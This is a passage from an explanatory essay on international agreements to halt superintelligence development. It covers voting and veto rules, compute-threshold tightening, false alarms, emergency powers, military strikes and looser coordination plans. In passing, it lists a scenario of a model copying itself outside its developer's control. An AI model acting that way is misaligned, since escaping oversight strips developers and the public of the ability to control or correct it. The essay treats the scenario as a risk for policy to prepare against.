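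The other member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. A government that had decided to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. The paper mentions stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres. These would make it harder to leave, but also riskier to join.

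### Rules that might prevent deadlock

A qualified majority would change nothing in a council of two, because only one member would be left to outvote the other. In a larger council, the main powers could demand votes in proportion to their importance. Suppose the United States has 40 votes, China has 25 and the smaller members have 35 between them, and a change needs 65. The United States can block a change alone, because the rest of the council has only 60 votes, but China cannot, because the council has 75 without it. If China insisted on raising the requirement to 76, it would have a veto too. But the two powers, with 65 votes between them, could then no longer pass a change on their own, and the smaller members could block one by voting together. An outvoted power could still leave, so majority voting is better suited to settling disputes among the smaller members than between the United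 States and China.

The members could avoid votes on tightening by agreeing at the start that the monitoring threshold will fall to a third of its previous level each year unless they all decide otherwise. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the threshold would stay equally strict. If they improved sixfold each year, it would loosen fourfold over two years, compared with 36-fold if nobody changed it. The ozone treaty let a large majority tighten its limits, but this rule would tighten the threshold even if the members were evenly split.

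The threshold might fall too far. Even if the ban on research worked and progress stopped, the threshold would still fall to a ninth of its original level after two years. A single H100 takes 117 days to perform 10^22 calculations but would reach the new threshold in 13, so a student training a small model might need permission from American and Chinese inspectors. One stubborn member could also refuse to raise the threshold again.

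The members could instead agree in advance on what would trigger a change, such as a small model passing a test of dangerous abilities. This postpones the argument until someone has to decide whether the model passed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, and that missed alarms let harm build up.

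False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the technical body tests 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test detects 9 of those but also flags 19 of the 190 safe models, so only about a third of the alarms are real. Requiring a second, independent test of the same quality to confirm each alarm would cut the false alarms to about 2, but would also miss about 2 dangerous models instead of 1.

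If emergency powers lasted a year instead of thirty days, the members would have time to study the evidence before voting. But an official who could restrict a country's AI industry for a year would be very powerful, and might misjudge the danger or favour one side. The United States and China would therefore fight harder over whom to appoint. If they could not agree, the office might stay empty and nobody could use the emergency powers.

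A small founding club avoids many of these problems at first, and the draft proposes starting with just two powers. Abecassis, one of its authors, compares the plan to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. But other countries would have to obey rules they had no vote on. Scher and colleagues expect them to join because only members could buy AI chips, and because the two powers could impose sanctions. If those countries demanded seats on the council in return, each new seat would add another veto.

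The members of a club could also build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours this approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Such a project would be more feasible than one led by the United Nations and less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. But it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or a conflict. Centralising development could also concentrate power and invite abuse.

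Automatic tightening is the best way to handle a disagreement between two powerful members, because neither has to give way. They might accept it if each could postpone a step once, for up to six months. A six-month delay would loosen the threshold by a factor of about 1.7 if progress is threefold a year, or 2.4 if it is sixfold, which is much less than an open-ended veto could. But no rule could keep a major power in the agreement against its will.

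### The case against a strict coalition

The draft makes sense only if the danger is great, and experts disagree about that. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform people at every task. They argue that governments would not accept even a 10 percent risk of extinction from any other technology. This is a strong argument for governments that believe the figure, but a government that puts the risk at 0.1 percent might prefer a less restrictive policy.

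Critics can also object to the power the agreement would give states. Governments would know where nearly all the advanced chips were and would track the people able to use them, which would be useful to a dictator. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling superintelligence. That would be worse, but only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeyed them.

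The provision for military strikes is at least as worrying. A government acting on mistaken intelligence could bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. The draft asks members not to treat justified strikes as acts of aggression, but a country under attack is unlikely to wait for the council's review, which its attacker could block. Scher and colleagues argue that states might attack anyway if they feared superintelligence enough. They say clear rules would at least make those states' actions more predictable, but such rules could also make an attack easier to justify.

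Finally, the halt might not work. The authors warn that a new method could make large numbers of chips unnecessary. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not clearly able to speed up AI research much. Once models could do that, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as how they trained them, which is much harder.

### Looser coordination

Mengesha proposes a more modest arrangement. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would prepare for failures together without having to agree on a common limit. A public authority would keep a register of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control. Each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.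 Organisations might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Mengesha argues that transparency may improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments. In experiments on climate cooperation, people contributed much less when they did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, partly because they doubted that others would act. Knowing others' plans might reduce that doubt. Other fields have precedents for sharing information, such as international health rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

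Under looser coordination, nobody has to approve anyone else's plan, so one objector cannot stop the rest. Suppose five organisations each have a 60 percent chance of acting when they should, independently of the others. If a warning from any one of them is enough, the chance of a warning is 99 percent. But if all five must refrain from training a dangerous model, the chance that they all do is 8 percent. Looser coordination is therefore much better at spreading warnings than at enforcing restraint. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague, since a clear commitment limits their freedom and may help their competitors.

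Supporters of a strict agreement could still start with smaller steps. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. The early steps would not require either country to give up an AI system it wanted to build, and they would make a later agreement easier to negotiate and monitor. In the meantime, however, better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips needed to train an advanced system, so inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips.
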